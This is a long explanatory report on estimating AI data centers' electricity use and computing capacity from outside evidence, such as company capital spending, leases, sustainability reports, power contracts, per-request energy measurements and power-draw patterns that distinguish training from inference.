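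A data center that connects to an existing power plant leaves different evidence from one that builds its own. In Texas, the plant's owner has to notify ERCOT, which studies the effect on the grid, and then get approval from the state's utility commission. If the plant's output stayed the same, the power it delivers to the grid would also fall by roughly the size of the new load.

Gas supply could reveal how much electricity an off-grid site uses. A generator that turns 38% of the gas's energy into electricity burns about 600,000 cubic meters a day to produce 100 megawatts. That requires a substantial pipeline, and the pipeline company has its own meter. A 1-megawatt site would need only about 6,000 cubic meters a day, and its single generator would look much like a hospital's backup unit, though running it day and night would be more noticeable.

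## Company accounts, sustainability reports and power purchase agreements

A company that generates its own electricity can avoid the utility's meter, but it still has to buy the generators, and if it is listed on a stock exchange, it has to publish its spending in quarterly accounts. Most large cloud companies also publish an annual sustainability report and announce long-term contracts to buy electricity. These documents mostly cover a whole company, so they seldom help locate a site. They are more useful for checking the size of a fleet, if the observer knows what each figure includes.

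### What companies spend, and when they record it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things a company will use for years, such as land, buildings and servers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its figures for July to September 2026 on October 28, four weeks after the quarter ended. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 to 740 billion in all of 2026, but they don't all count the same things as capex.

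| Company | Capex planned for 2026, as of late October | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Includes warehouses and the delivery network |
| Google | $195 to 205 billion | Leaves out TPUs that Google holds as inventory to sell |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Includes some leases at full value as soon as they begin |
| Meta | $135 to 145 billion | Includes the same kind of lease only as Meta pays it off |

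Spending plans may also prove wrong. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Rijo (2026) calculates that it would need to spend $63 to 73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23 to 42% more, to reach its planned range for the year.

Capex also depends on how a company's leases are classified. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase and an operating lease much like rent. Microsoft counts finance leases in its capex but not operating leases, as its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explains in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A common accounting test treats a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the building's remaining life. A 15-year lease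 covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases and excluded from its capex.

An accounting change alone cut Microsoft's forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although CFO Dive reports that its plans stayed largely the same. The later cut to $170 billion reflected a delay, because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity that Microsoft had arranged to rent. Accounting therefore explains three-quarters of the $20 billion fall, though the forecasts alone might suggest that Microsoft had scaled back by the full amount.

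Accounts also list what a company has promised to pay later. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. BTW Media points out that this money doesn't represent computing capacity customers can already use, and that Microsoft does not disclose the locations, landlords or megawatts. The leases are an early sign of growth, since the buildings may still be under construction.

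Purchase commitments are orders and other contracts that oblige a company to buy. Microsoft had $194.1 billion of them, primarily for data centers, and $169 billion falls due by June 2027. They are probably a better guide to the next year's equipment than the leases, because most lease payments come later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not started. The purchase commitments are nearly five times Microsoft's, but they cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run for many years, so they don't mean that Google is about to install nearly five times as much equipment.

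Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its expected life. It starts when the asset is ready for use, so a rise in depreciation is better evidence of working equipment than a rise in capex, which may include a half-finished building. The annual amount depends on the assumed life, so a $1 billion building adds $67 million a year to a company's costs at 15 years and $40 million at 25. Depreciation continues at the same rate whether the servers are busy or idle.

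### From dollars to accelerators

An observer can turn capex into a rough number of accelerators:

- Accelerators bought = capex × share spent on short-lived assets × accelerators' share of that ÷ price per accelerator

According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026), Microsoft had $45.2 billion of capital expenditure between July and September 2026. It spent around three-quarters of this, or about $34 billion, on short-lived assets (mainly chips and servers, as opposed to buildings).

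Microsoft does not publish the other two terms. Suppose that accelerators took between half and four-fifths of the $34 billion, with the rest going to ordinary processors, storage and networks, and that each accelerator cost $33,000 to $42,000, the range Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in early 2025. Microsoft would have bought between 400,000 and 820,000 accelerators, or 1.0 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. At 1,200 watts per chip and an overhead factor of 1.74, they would need 0.8 to 1.7 gigawatts of IT power.

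Microsoft's figures allow a rough check. In its call on the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft said it had added "another gigawatt of capacity". Its capex for that quarter was $31.9 billion. At the same ratio, $45.2 billion would buy 1.4 gigawatts, which is within the range. The check is weak because a data center that opens in one quarter contains equipment bought in earlier quarters, and buildings on operating leases add capacity without adding capex. Microsoft also buys AMD's chips and makes its own, and the prices of these chips may be very different.

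The estimate for one company is uncertain by a factor of two, and the company could have put the chips anywhere. Microsoft reported opening 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, but a data center can be almost any size. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, a Russian trade report, puts Microsoft's total capacity at about 12 gigawatts. If the company has around 500 data centers, they average 24 megawatts each, while the largest AI sites approach or exceed a gigawatt.

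### What sustainability reports add

Sustainability reports usually appear around the middle of the following year, so the electricity a company used in January becomes public about 18 months later. But they contain one of the few public measures of energy use. An auditor's letter published by Google gives Alphabet's total energy consumption in 2025 as 44,046,500 megawatt-hours, an average of 5.0 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours. The total covers offices as well as data centers, and fuel as well as electricity. Because consumption grew quickly during the year, Google was probably using more than the average by December.

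Reports often present the resulting emissions in two ways:

- Location-based emissions = electricity used × average emissions per megawatt-hour on the local grid
- Market-based emissions = electricity used × emissions per megawatt-hour of the power the company has contracted to buy

A data center that uses 1 million megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour has location-based emissions of 400,000 tonnes. If its owner buys renewable energy certificates for all of that electricity, its market-based emissions are zero. The location-based figure is therefore the better one for estimating computing, because it grows with electricity use. If a company reported 400,000 tonnes for one country, and that country's grid was known to average 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, an observer could calculate that the company used 1 million megawatt-hours there, or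 114 megawatts on average.

Companies differ in how much they publish about each site. In past sustainability reports, Google has listed PUE and water use by campus, and Meta has gone further by listing electricity use by data center. Microsoft and Amazon have published PUE by region, but Amazon has generally not published its total electricity use. In a call with investors, Alphabet (2026) said it now publishes more information on each project, including water use, and identifies itself as the company behind a project no later than the first application or public meeting. It has also stopped using non-disclosure agreements with state and local governments. These changes make its new sites easier to identify, but an operator that wanted to hide a site would have no reason to make them.

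Electricity use is a far more useful measure of a site's size than PUE, which can be the same at 10 megawatts as at 500. Google's head of energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said on the call that Google's data centers used 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. Since Google's own average PUE is 1.09, that implies an industry PUE of about 1.5. Using the industry figure to estimate a Google site's IT power from its total power would therefore give a result about 30% too low.

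Water use can give a lower limit on the heat a site releases. For example, a site that evaporated 1.3 million tonnes of water in a year must have released at least 100 megawatts of heat on average, and may have released more through dry coolers. Low water use is harder to interpret because Google, for example, uses air cooling where local water supplies are under stress, so two equally busy sites can report very different amounts.

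### Why a 500-megawatt solar contract is not a 500-megawatt data center

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. Companies often announce a PPA when they sign it, which can be years before the plant opens. The announced figure is usually the plant's nameplate capacity, which is its maximum output. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum. The table applies typical US capacity factors to a 500-megawatt contract.

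| Plant | Capacity factor | Average output | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25% | 125 MW | 1.1 million MWh |
| Wind | 35% | 175 MW | 1.5 million MWh |
| Nuclear | 92% | 460 MW | 4.0 million MWh |

If a data center draws 60 to 80% of its capacity on average, a solar contract that yields an average of 125 megawatts would match a data center with a capacity of about 160 to 210 megawatts. At the same draw, a 500-megawatt data center would use 300 to 400 megawatts and need 1,200 to 1,600 megawatts of solar panels to match it.

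Even then, the company usually matches only annual totals, comparing the electricity its contracts produced in a year with what it used. On a sunny day at noon, the 500-megawatt plant might produce 375 megawatts more than a 125-megawatt load needs, and at night the data center would take all its power from other plants. The two annual totals can still be equal. Alphabet reported 100% renewable electricity for 2025 on this annual basis, and its calculation also counts renewable power that was already on the grids its facilities use.

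Under a virtual power purchase agreement, a plant sells its electricity on its local market, and the buyer and the plant's owner settle the difference between the market price and an agreed one. The buyer receives the renewable certificates but no electricity, so its data centers could be on the other side of the country. Google has said that, where regulation allows, it may put new generation next to a data center or deliver the power through the wholesale market. Only generation next to a data center points to a particular site. Google also aims eventually to match its electricity use with carbon-free energy in every hour, which would make its contracts a better guide to when and where it uses power.

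One contract is also small next to a large company's total energy use. The solar plant's 1.1 million megawatt-hours are about a fortieth of the energy Alphabet used in 2025. Several contracts in one region are stronger evidence that a company expects to grow there, although it may just have found cheap solar power.

Headlines can make other energy deals look like PPAs. In October 2026 Google announced an agreement for a gigawatt of "virtual power plants" on PJM's grid, which combine many small customers who can cut their use or supply power when the grid is under stress. That gigawatt is not electricity for a data center. Google's separate agreements to turn down up to a gigawatt of its own demand are better evidence of its power use, because a company can't cut a gigawatt unless it is using at least that much.

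Alphabet's accounts contain an even earlier sign of future contracts. In the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its 2025 accounts, it disclosed guarantees of up to $5.7 billion for equipment that other companies were buying to fulfil its future PPAs. The equipment takes a long time to deliver, so Alphabet can give the guarantees well before it receives any power. The note gives only the total and does not list the plants.

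### When several companies share one data center

The accounts are easiest to interpret when one company owns the building and the chips and runs its own models on them, but these roles are often split between companies. A developer may own the building, a specialist cloud company such as CoreWeave may own the chips, a larger cloud company may rent them, and an AI developer may run its models there. ServerNews lists CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Iren and Nebius among the companies that supply Microsoft in this way. The table shows how one hypothetical 100-megawatt site would appear in the documents.

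| Company | In its accounts | In its sustainability report |
|---|---|---|
| Building's owner | The building as capex and the rent as future revenue | May count the tenant's electricity, or only the tenant's emissions |
| Specialist cloud | The chips as capex and the building as a lease | Should count the electricity if it runs the servers, but may publish no report |
| Large cloud company | A lease or a purchase commitment | May include the emissions among those of its suppliers, without the megawatt-hours |
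| AI developer | Computing costs, often unpublished because the company is private | Often no report |

If all four companies announced the same 100 megawatts of new capacity, adding up the announcements would give 400 megawatts. Financial figures overlap too, because the rent one company promises to pay is revenue another expects to receive. Google's backlog of future revenue includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake. If Crux AI published its own spending commitments, the same $16.8 billion could be counted twice.

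Guarantees can add another entry for the same data center. Rijo reports that Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion to back other companies' data centers and power equipment, and would pay some data centers' bills if their tenants failed to. This is evidence that the buildings are going up and that Google has an interest in them, but it doesn't show that Google will use them. Adding the $98.5 billion to the tenants' own leases would count the same buildings twice.

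Company disclosures can also miss a site completely. The combined capex of the four large companies leaves out a specialist cloud's chips, even if Microsoft uses every one of them. In sustainability reports, whether a site's electricity is counted depends on which company claims operational control. If the building's owner assigns the electricity to its tenant and the tenant publishes no report, neither company reports it.

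To avoid both errors, an observer has to use one layer throughout. Counting chips by owner works for measuring capacity, because each chip has one owner.

### AI, inference and everything else

Company accounts and sustainability reports combine AI with email, video and ordinary cloud storage. Google's cloud revenue includes AI services, older cloud products and TPU sales, and Alphabet's energy total also includes Search and YouTube.

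Chip counts allow a rough estimate of AI's share of a company's power use. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that fleet was growing 2.5-fold a year and new chips took three months to start running, an average of about 2.6 million ran during the year. At 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts of IT power each, a PUE of 1.09 and an average draw of 60 to 80%, they would have used 1.4 to 3.0 gigawatts. That is about 25 to 60% of Alphabet's 5.0 gigawatts, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

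The split between inference and training is even harder to determine from company accounts. Microsoft's annual report describes its planned capex as supporting "growth in our cloud offerings and our investments in AI training and other infrastructure", but gives no amount for any of them. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, said that roughly half of the $34.9 billion of capex between July and September 2025 went to processors for Azure customers, Microsoft's own applications, research by its product teams and the replacement of old equipment. She did not break this figure down by use. Serving Microsoft's own applications is mostly inference and research probably includes much of the training, but Azure customers do both.

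Meta's management told investors that Muse, the company's new AI app that carries out tasks for users, needs a great deal of computing (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). That suggests inference is driving some of Meta's spending, but Love and Soper do not report how much.

The most useful exception is a count of tokens. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that in late October 2026 customers' direct use of Google's models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, more than four times as many as a year earlier. If 10,000 H100-equivalents can produce 0.29 to 1.5 trillion tokens a day, Google would need between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to serve them. The true number could be lower, because the count probably includes input tokens, which take less computing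 than output. The count also leaves out the Gemini app and AI answers in Search, so it covers only part of Google's inference. Google has published the energy that a typical Gemini prompt uses, but estimating the app's total energy use would also require the number of prompts.

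## Estimating inference electricity use from outside

Providers do not regularly publish how much electricity their inference uses, so outsiders calculate it in one of three ways:

- Request method: yearly electricity = requests per year × mean energy per request
- Accelerator method: yearly electricity = accelerators running × IT power per accelerator × average draw × PUE × inference share × 8,760 hours
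- Site method: yearly electricity = sum over known sites of (facility power × average draw × inference share) × 8,760 hours ÷ share of capacity that the known sites cover

Average draw is the equipment's average power use over the year, as a share of its maximum. The request method is bottom-up because it adds up small units. A top-down method starts from a large total, such as official electricity statistics, and assigns part of it to AI. The other two methods fall in between, since they add up chips or buildings and then divide the result between inference and training.

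### The energy of one chatbot request

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 watt-hours (Wh). *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that he based this on the specifications of Nvidia's older A100 chips, a model with 175 billion parameters and assumed prompt lengths. In an early measurement, researchers ran BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, for 18 days and recorded a similar 4 Wh per prompt, but their server handled prompts one at a time.

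Commercial services batch requests, which cuts the energy per request enormously. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate it as:

- Energy per request = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second from the whole server × PUE

Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7.1 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. A 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of the server's time and uses 0.26 Wh, or 0.31 Wh at a PUE of 1.2. Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ran this calculation 10,000 times for large open models with varying inputs and also got a median of 0.31 Wh. Half of their results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

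Other estimates from 2025 are close to this. Epoch AI calculated 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average query without explaining how OpenAI calculated it. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) uses published data on how fast a model answers through its public interface. It multiplies the response time by an assumed share of a server's power and by PUE, which gives 0.42 Wh for a 300-token answer from GPT-4o. The method works for models whose owners disclose nothing, but the share of power is a guess because a customer can't observe how many other people are using the server.

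In August 2025 Elsworth and colleagues at Google published what they describe as the first measurement of inference electricity use in a working service. They metered the power supplies of the computers that serve Gemini, including those running the smaller models that route and check prompts, and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. The accelerators used 58% of this and idle machines held in reserve used 10%. Cooling and power losses took about 8%, based on Google's PUE of 1.09, leaving about a quarter for ordinary processors and memory.

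When Google counted only active accelerators, as many studies do, it estimated 0.10 Wh per Gemini prompt. This is less than the 0.14 Wh that accelerators contribute to its full estimate, because the narrower method also sampled only busy machines in Google's most efficient data centers. The full estimate still leaves out training, networks outside the data center and users' devices. According to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, it also excludes images, video and Google's "deep research" feature, and no independent organization has verified it.

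| Estimate for one chat request | Wh | What it is | What it leaves out or hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | about 3 | Calculation for an early ChatGPT | Cooling, and the savings from batching |
| Altman, 2025 | 0.34 | "Average", from the company | The method and everything it counts |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 | Median of a model | Idle machines, which they add later for whole fleets |
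| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow | 0.10 | Median, measured | Processors, memory, idle machines, cooling |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full | 0.24 | Median, measured | Training, outside networks, images and video |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 0.6 | Estimate for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | Little, since it adds a share of the energy for developing the model |

The last row comes from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide. Its figure is twice Epoch AI's earlier one, partly because it includes more in the total.

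*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of electricity use, shows how much they depend on the model and deployment being estimated. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100, even after Bahi adjusts them to count the same equipment. The five that describe a large chat service's default model or a typical large deployment differ by a factor of only 1.8.

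The fall from 3 Wh to 0.24 Wh reflects a real drop in energy use as well as a corrected estimate. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting figure of about 8 Wh. De Vries's figure may therefore have been reasonable for some services in 2023, and any energy figure for one request needs a date.

### Reasoning answers and agent tasks

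Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. For answers with a median length of 5,000 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.9 Wh, about 13 times as much as for an ordinary answer. Jegham and colleagues estimate 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting with a 10,000-token input. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on cutting the carbon emissions of AI agents, points out that the 33.8 Wh figure assumes no caching, which is the reuse of stored results for text the model has already processed.

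Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues, so the value depends heavily on their assumptions about server power.

Agents use far more electricity per prompt than chat does, because they call a model many times for one task and reread their earlier work at each step. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, analyzed eight weeks of his own coding-agent logs in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this took about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the median for a chat prompt.

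In the logs Hausfather analyzed, cached input made up 96% of the tokens, and text the agent wrote made up only 0.4%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy a cached token takes. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% of the energy of a new input token, because that is the ratio of their prices, and tested values from 1% to 25%. He also ran the logs through three published methods for converting tokens to energy. The results agree to within a factor of about two either way, but none of the methods is based on measurements of the models he used.

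Simon Couch did a similar analysis in January 2026 and estimated 41 Wh for a typical session, compared with Hausfather's 600 Wh. Almost all of the difference comes from the amount of work they gave the agent. Couch's session processed 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's about ten million, so both estimates come to 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens.

A few energy-intensive requests can also use most of the electricity consumed by a large group of users. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a mix of chat, document, coding and reasoning requests. The median request used 0.30 Wh, but the mean was 0.80 Wh, and the most energy-intensive 10% of requests used 58% of the energy. The request method requires the mean, but Google and Microsoft's researchers published medians. Garland and Heneghan calculate that a university that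 multiplies a typical figure by the number of prompts its users type would currently miss about 70% of the electricity. In their 2030 scenario, where agents make many more calls, it would miss 93%.

### A year of ChatGPT messages

Estimates for ChatGPT show how errors in the request method combine. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Garland and Heneghan cite 2025 data that imply 26 messages a week per weekly user, or 3.7 billion messages a day at that number of users. The low value below is the 2.5 billion messages a day reported for July 2025. The high value, 7 billion, assumes that every weekly user uses ChatGPT as much as its active users at Cedarville University in Ohio, who averaged about 49 interactions a week.

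The energy input counts only servers busy with a message, so that idle time and cooling can be added separately. The low value of 0.2 Wh is Google's median excluding idle machines and overhead. The middle value is Garland and Heneghan's mean with the same exclusions. The high value assumes that 30% of messages get a reasoning answer that uses 4.7 Wh, Bahi's figure.

Energy use per request also depends on utilization. In the simulated site that Vercellino and colleagues studied, servers that were busy 60% of the time used 11% more energy per request than fully busy ones, and servers that were busy 20% of the time used 65% more.

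| Input | Low | Middle | High | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2.5 billion | 3.7 billion | 7 billion | 20% |
| Mean IT energy per message | 0.2 Wh | 0.5 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 75% |
| Utilization | 80% (× 1.04) | 60% (× 1.11) | 20% (× 1.65) | 4% |
| PUE | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1% |
| Electricity per year | 0.2 TWh | 0.9 TWh | 8.9 TWh | |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. All four inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest values at once, so the bottom row exaggerates the uncertainty. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, they combine as:

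- ln(combined high ÷ low) = √(sum of the squares of ln(high ÷ low) for each input)

This gives a range of 0.4 to 4.3 TWh a year, a factor of ten. Knowing the exact PUE would hardly narrow the range, but knowing the mean energy per message would narrow it to a factor of about three.

The calculation leaves out coding agents, which could use more electricity than the chat messages. Hausfather's agent use comes to about 1.1 MWh a year. If ten million people used agents as heavily, they would need about 11 TWh a year, more than twice the top of the range for ChatGPT messages.

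Counting tokens instead of messages does not solve the problem. Couch estimates that a million tokens take 39 Wh if they are cached input, 390 Wh if new input and 1,950 Wh if output. Customers' direct use of Google's models had reached 46 trillion tokens a day by late October 2026. That would take 0.7 TWh a year if every token were cached input, 33 TWh if every token were output and about 1 TWh with the mix in Hausfather's logs. Couch's figures are for a different company's models, so the gap between the two extremes is more reliable than any of the totals.

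### Totals for AI and for all data centers

The accelerator method gives much larger numbers. If the stock of 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold during 2026, an average of 26 million ran over the year. With 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts of IT power each, an average draw of 60 to 80% of that power, and a PUE of 1.09 to 1.4, they would use roughly 200 TWh. The range is about 130 to 320 TWh if the low and high estimates of the stock differ by a factor of two and the errors are combined as before.

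Two published estimates for 2026 agree with this. Gartner, a market research firm, expects data centers to use 565 TWh, with AI servers using 31% of that, or 175 TWh. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, and each 10 gigawatts used continuously equals 88 TWh a year. The three estimates may share some evidence about chip sales, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be.

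The share of computing used for inference is the hardest input to find. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* (2026), which argues for mandatory reporting, cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that inference may account for more than half of AI computing by 2030. Maksimov adds that companies publish too little data for an accurate assessment. An observer also can't find the share by estimating the computing used in well-known training runs and counting everything else as inference. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. Experiments and unreleased models took most of the rest.

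If inference's share is between 30 and 70%, inference used about 50 to 170 TWh in 2026. The share accounts for almost half of that uncertainty, and the number of accelerators accounts for about 30%.

Using the middle estimates, ChatGPT's messages account for only about 1% of total inference electricity use. The rest would have to include agents, other companies' services, images and video, and older kinds of AI such as video captioning systems. Some of the gap could also be error, since the accelerator method counts every chip as running even if it is mostly idle.

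Under the site method, Google's Omaha site, with 237 megawatts of IT power, would use 1.7 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.2 and an average draw of 70%. That is about twice the middle estimate for all ChatGPT messages. This method has a different weakness, which is coverage. Adding up many sites partly cancels the errors at individual sites, but it doesn't correct for errors in how much the data covers. The interval for the coverage of Epoch AI's database is 30 to 79%, so if its sites used 100 TWh, the world total could be anywhere from 127 to 333 TWh.

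Estimates for data centers of every kind are better known, and they are models too.

| Total | Electricity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US data centers, 2023 (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) | 176 TWh | Model built from types of equipment, plus cooling |
| World, 2024 (International Energy Agency, IEA) | 415 TWh | Model |
| World, 2025 (IEA) | 485 TWh | Model |
| World, 2025 (Gartner) | 447 TWh | Model |
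| World, 2026 (Gartner) | 565 TWh | Forecast, published in June 2026 |
| AI, 2026 (accelerator method) | 130 to 320 TWh | Calculation from chip sales and power |
| Inference, 2026 (accelerator method) | 50 to 170 TWh | The same, with an assumed share of 30 to 70% |

The Lawrence Berkeley model adds up AI servers, other servers, storage and networks. The IEA and Gartner totals for 2025 differ by only 8%. This supports their estimates of overall electricity use but is weak evidence about AI's use, since most of the electricity in both totals goes to other computing. Forecasts vary much more. Lawrence Berkeley's forecast for the United States in 2028 ranges from 325 to 580 TWh.

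### Checks against measurements

Analysts have compared some of these estimation models with measurements, mostly for open AI models on known servers. Oviedo and colleagues list their estimates beside results from groups that metered the same AI models, after adjusting the measurements to the same hardware and number format.

| Model | Estimate (Wh per request) | Measurement (Wh per request) |
|---|---|---|
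| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.04 and 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long answers | 10.6 | 20.9 |

The estimates differ from the measurements by about a factor of two, some above and some below. Most of the measurements count only the GPUs, so the estimates for the two Llama models should be higher than the measured values. This makes the low estimate for Mixtral look worse. The DeepSeek gap is easier to explain, because the measured answers averaged 11,287 tokens, while the estimate assumed a median of 5,000.

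Garland and Heneghan tested their model on server speed, which determines energy if power is fixed. They tuned it on six benchmark results and predicted 13 others, 12 of them to within a factor of two of the measured speed. On average, its predicted speeds were 4% too low. But the benchmarks cover open AI models with known designs, and their model is mainly used for closed ones.

Some assumptions, such as a server's maximum power, are easier to check. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18% below its rated 10.2. Bahi tested his own adjustment for missing equipment on Google's data. It predicted 0.17 Wh for the full system from the accelerator-only figure of 0.10 Wh, 28% below the 0.24 Wh Google measured.

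Each of these checks covers a single model, server or prompt. They can't show whether an estimate of a whole company's inference electricity use is right, because checking that would require knowing the company's meter readings and the split between inference and training.

### Critics and defenders

Oviedo and colleagues argue that widely quoted estimates of electricity use per request were 4 to 20 times too high, because researchers ran models without batching or other standard optimizations. They warn policymakers against alarming claims based on such tests. They calculate that a billion ordinary requests a day would use 0.7 GWh daily, or 1.7 GWh if a tenth of them were long reasoning answers. They expect better chips and software to reduce the 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh. With modest improvements, even ten billion ordinary requests a day would use only about 1.2 TWh a year. They consider training,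 fast adoption and the concentration of new data centers a greater strain on the grid.

Oviedo and colleagues also recall earlier forecasts that failed. A 1999 forecast put the internet at half of US electricity use by 2010, but data centers used only about 2% that year. A 2015 projection put data centers at 8,000 TWh worldwide by 2030, and Oviedo and colleagues now expect 600 to 800. That may be too low, since the IEA projects 945 TWh for 2030 and Gartner expects more than 1,200.

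Hausfather accepts the figures for chat but considers them increasingly irrelevant to how people use AI. Bahi's calculations support this view. A billion short chat answers a day would draw about 14 megawatts on average. If a billion people each sent 20 chat messages and gave ten tasks to agents every day, their use would draw 63 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centers in 2026. Nobody is forecasting that level of use, and the agent figure comes from one person's logs. But efficiency gains would have to be very large to offset the electricity demand from even a tenth of that use.

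David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, defends Google's measurement in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* because Google metered real servers, including idle ones, instead of modelling them. Critics who accept this can still object that multiplying a median for text prompts by the number of prompts doesn't give total electricity use. Garland and Heneghan want providers to publish the mean energy for each kind of task and the number of model calls that a typical request triggers.

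Maksimov criticizes the lack of company data. She cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators in which only Google had disclosed the electricity used by its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's. She wants Congress to require operators to report training and inference separately. The new federal survey of data centers would have to do the same before it could determine inference's share. Garland and Heneghan defend rough estimates in the meantime, arguing that an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough for a university to plan its budget or emissions. Their estimate for a university with 20,000 students is 17 megawatt-hours a year, with a range of 3 to 47.

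## Telling inference from training by power draw

Companies rarely publish how they split their AI computing between inference and training. Power measurements could help determine the split at each site, because inference and training draw power in different patterns over time. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for identifying from measurements what kind of computation a chip or site is running.

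### The beat of a training run

The accelerators in a large training run have to exchange results before any can start the next step. Each step therefore has a computing phase, in which the chips draw close to their maximum power, and a communication phase, in which they mostly wait for the network. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a new kind of rack power supply, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it starts to communicate. Because the chips are synchronized, their power drops at the same time. If 50,000 H100s running at 700 watts each dropped by 80%, the site's load would fall by 28 megawatts and return a moment later. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports that swings from training can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

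A training job's power cycle usually repeats about once a second, but its length depends on the model, the batch and the hardware. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measurements of large jobs on Nvidia H100 systems, with some swings repeating every second and others every tens of seconds. These swings can reach the power grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle a second.

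Vercellino and colleagues measured the pattern on a much smaller scale. They recorded power ten times a second while fine-tuning Llama-2 70B (adapting the finished model to new data) on 2 to 16 servers. Both the average power and the size of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power rises and falls together. The same was true when they trained an image generator, though its power was much more uneven. On 16 servers it ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, with especially large swings while the job tested the model by generating images.

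### Many users and no shared clock

Answering a request also has two phases, prompt processing and token generation. Prompt processing is brief and draws more power because the chip's arithmetic units work at full speed. During token generation, the chip spends much of its time waiting for its memory, and *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the power draw as flat. A busy server does both kinds of work for many users. It adds new requests to its batch and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work per step keeps changing and the power draw has no regular cycle. Neighboring servers handle different users' requests, so their power draw isn't synchronized.

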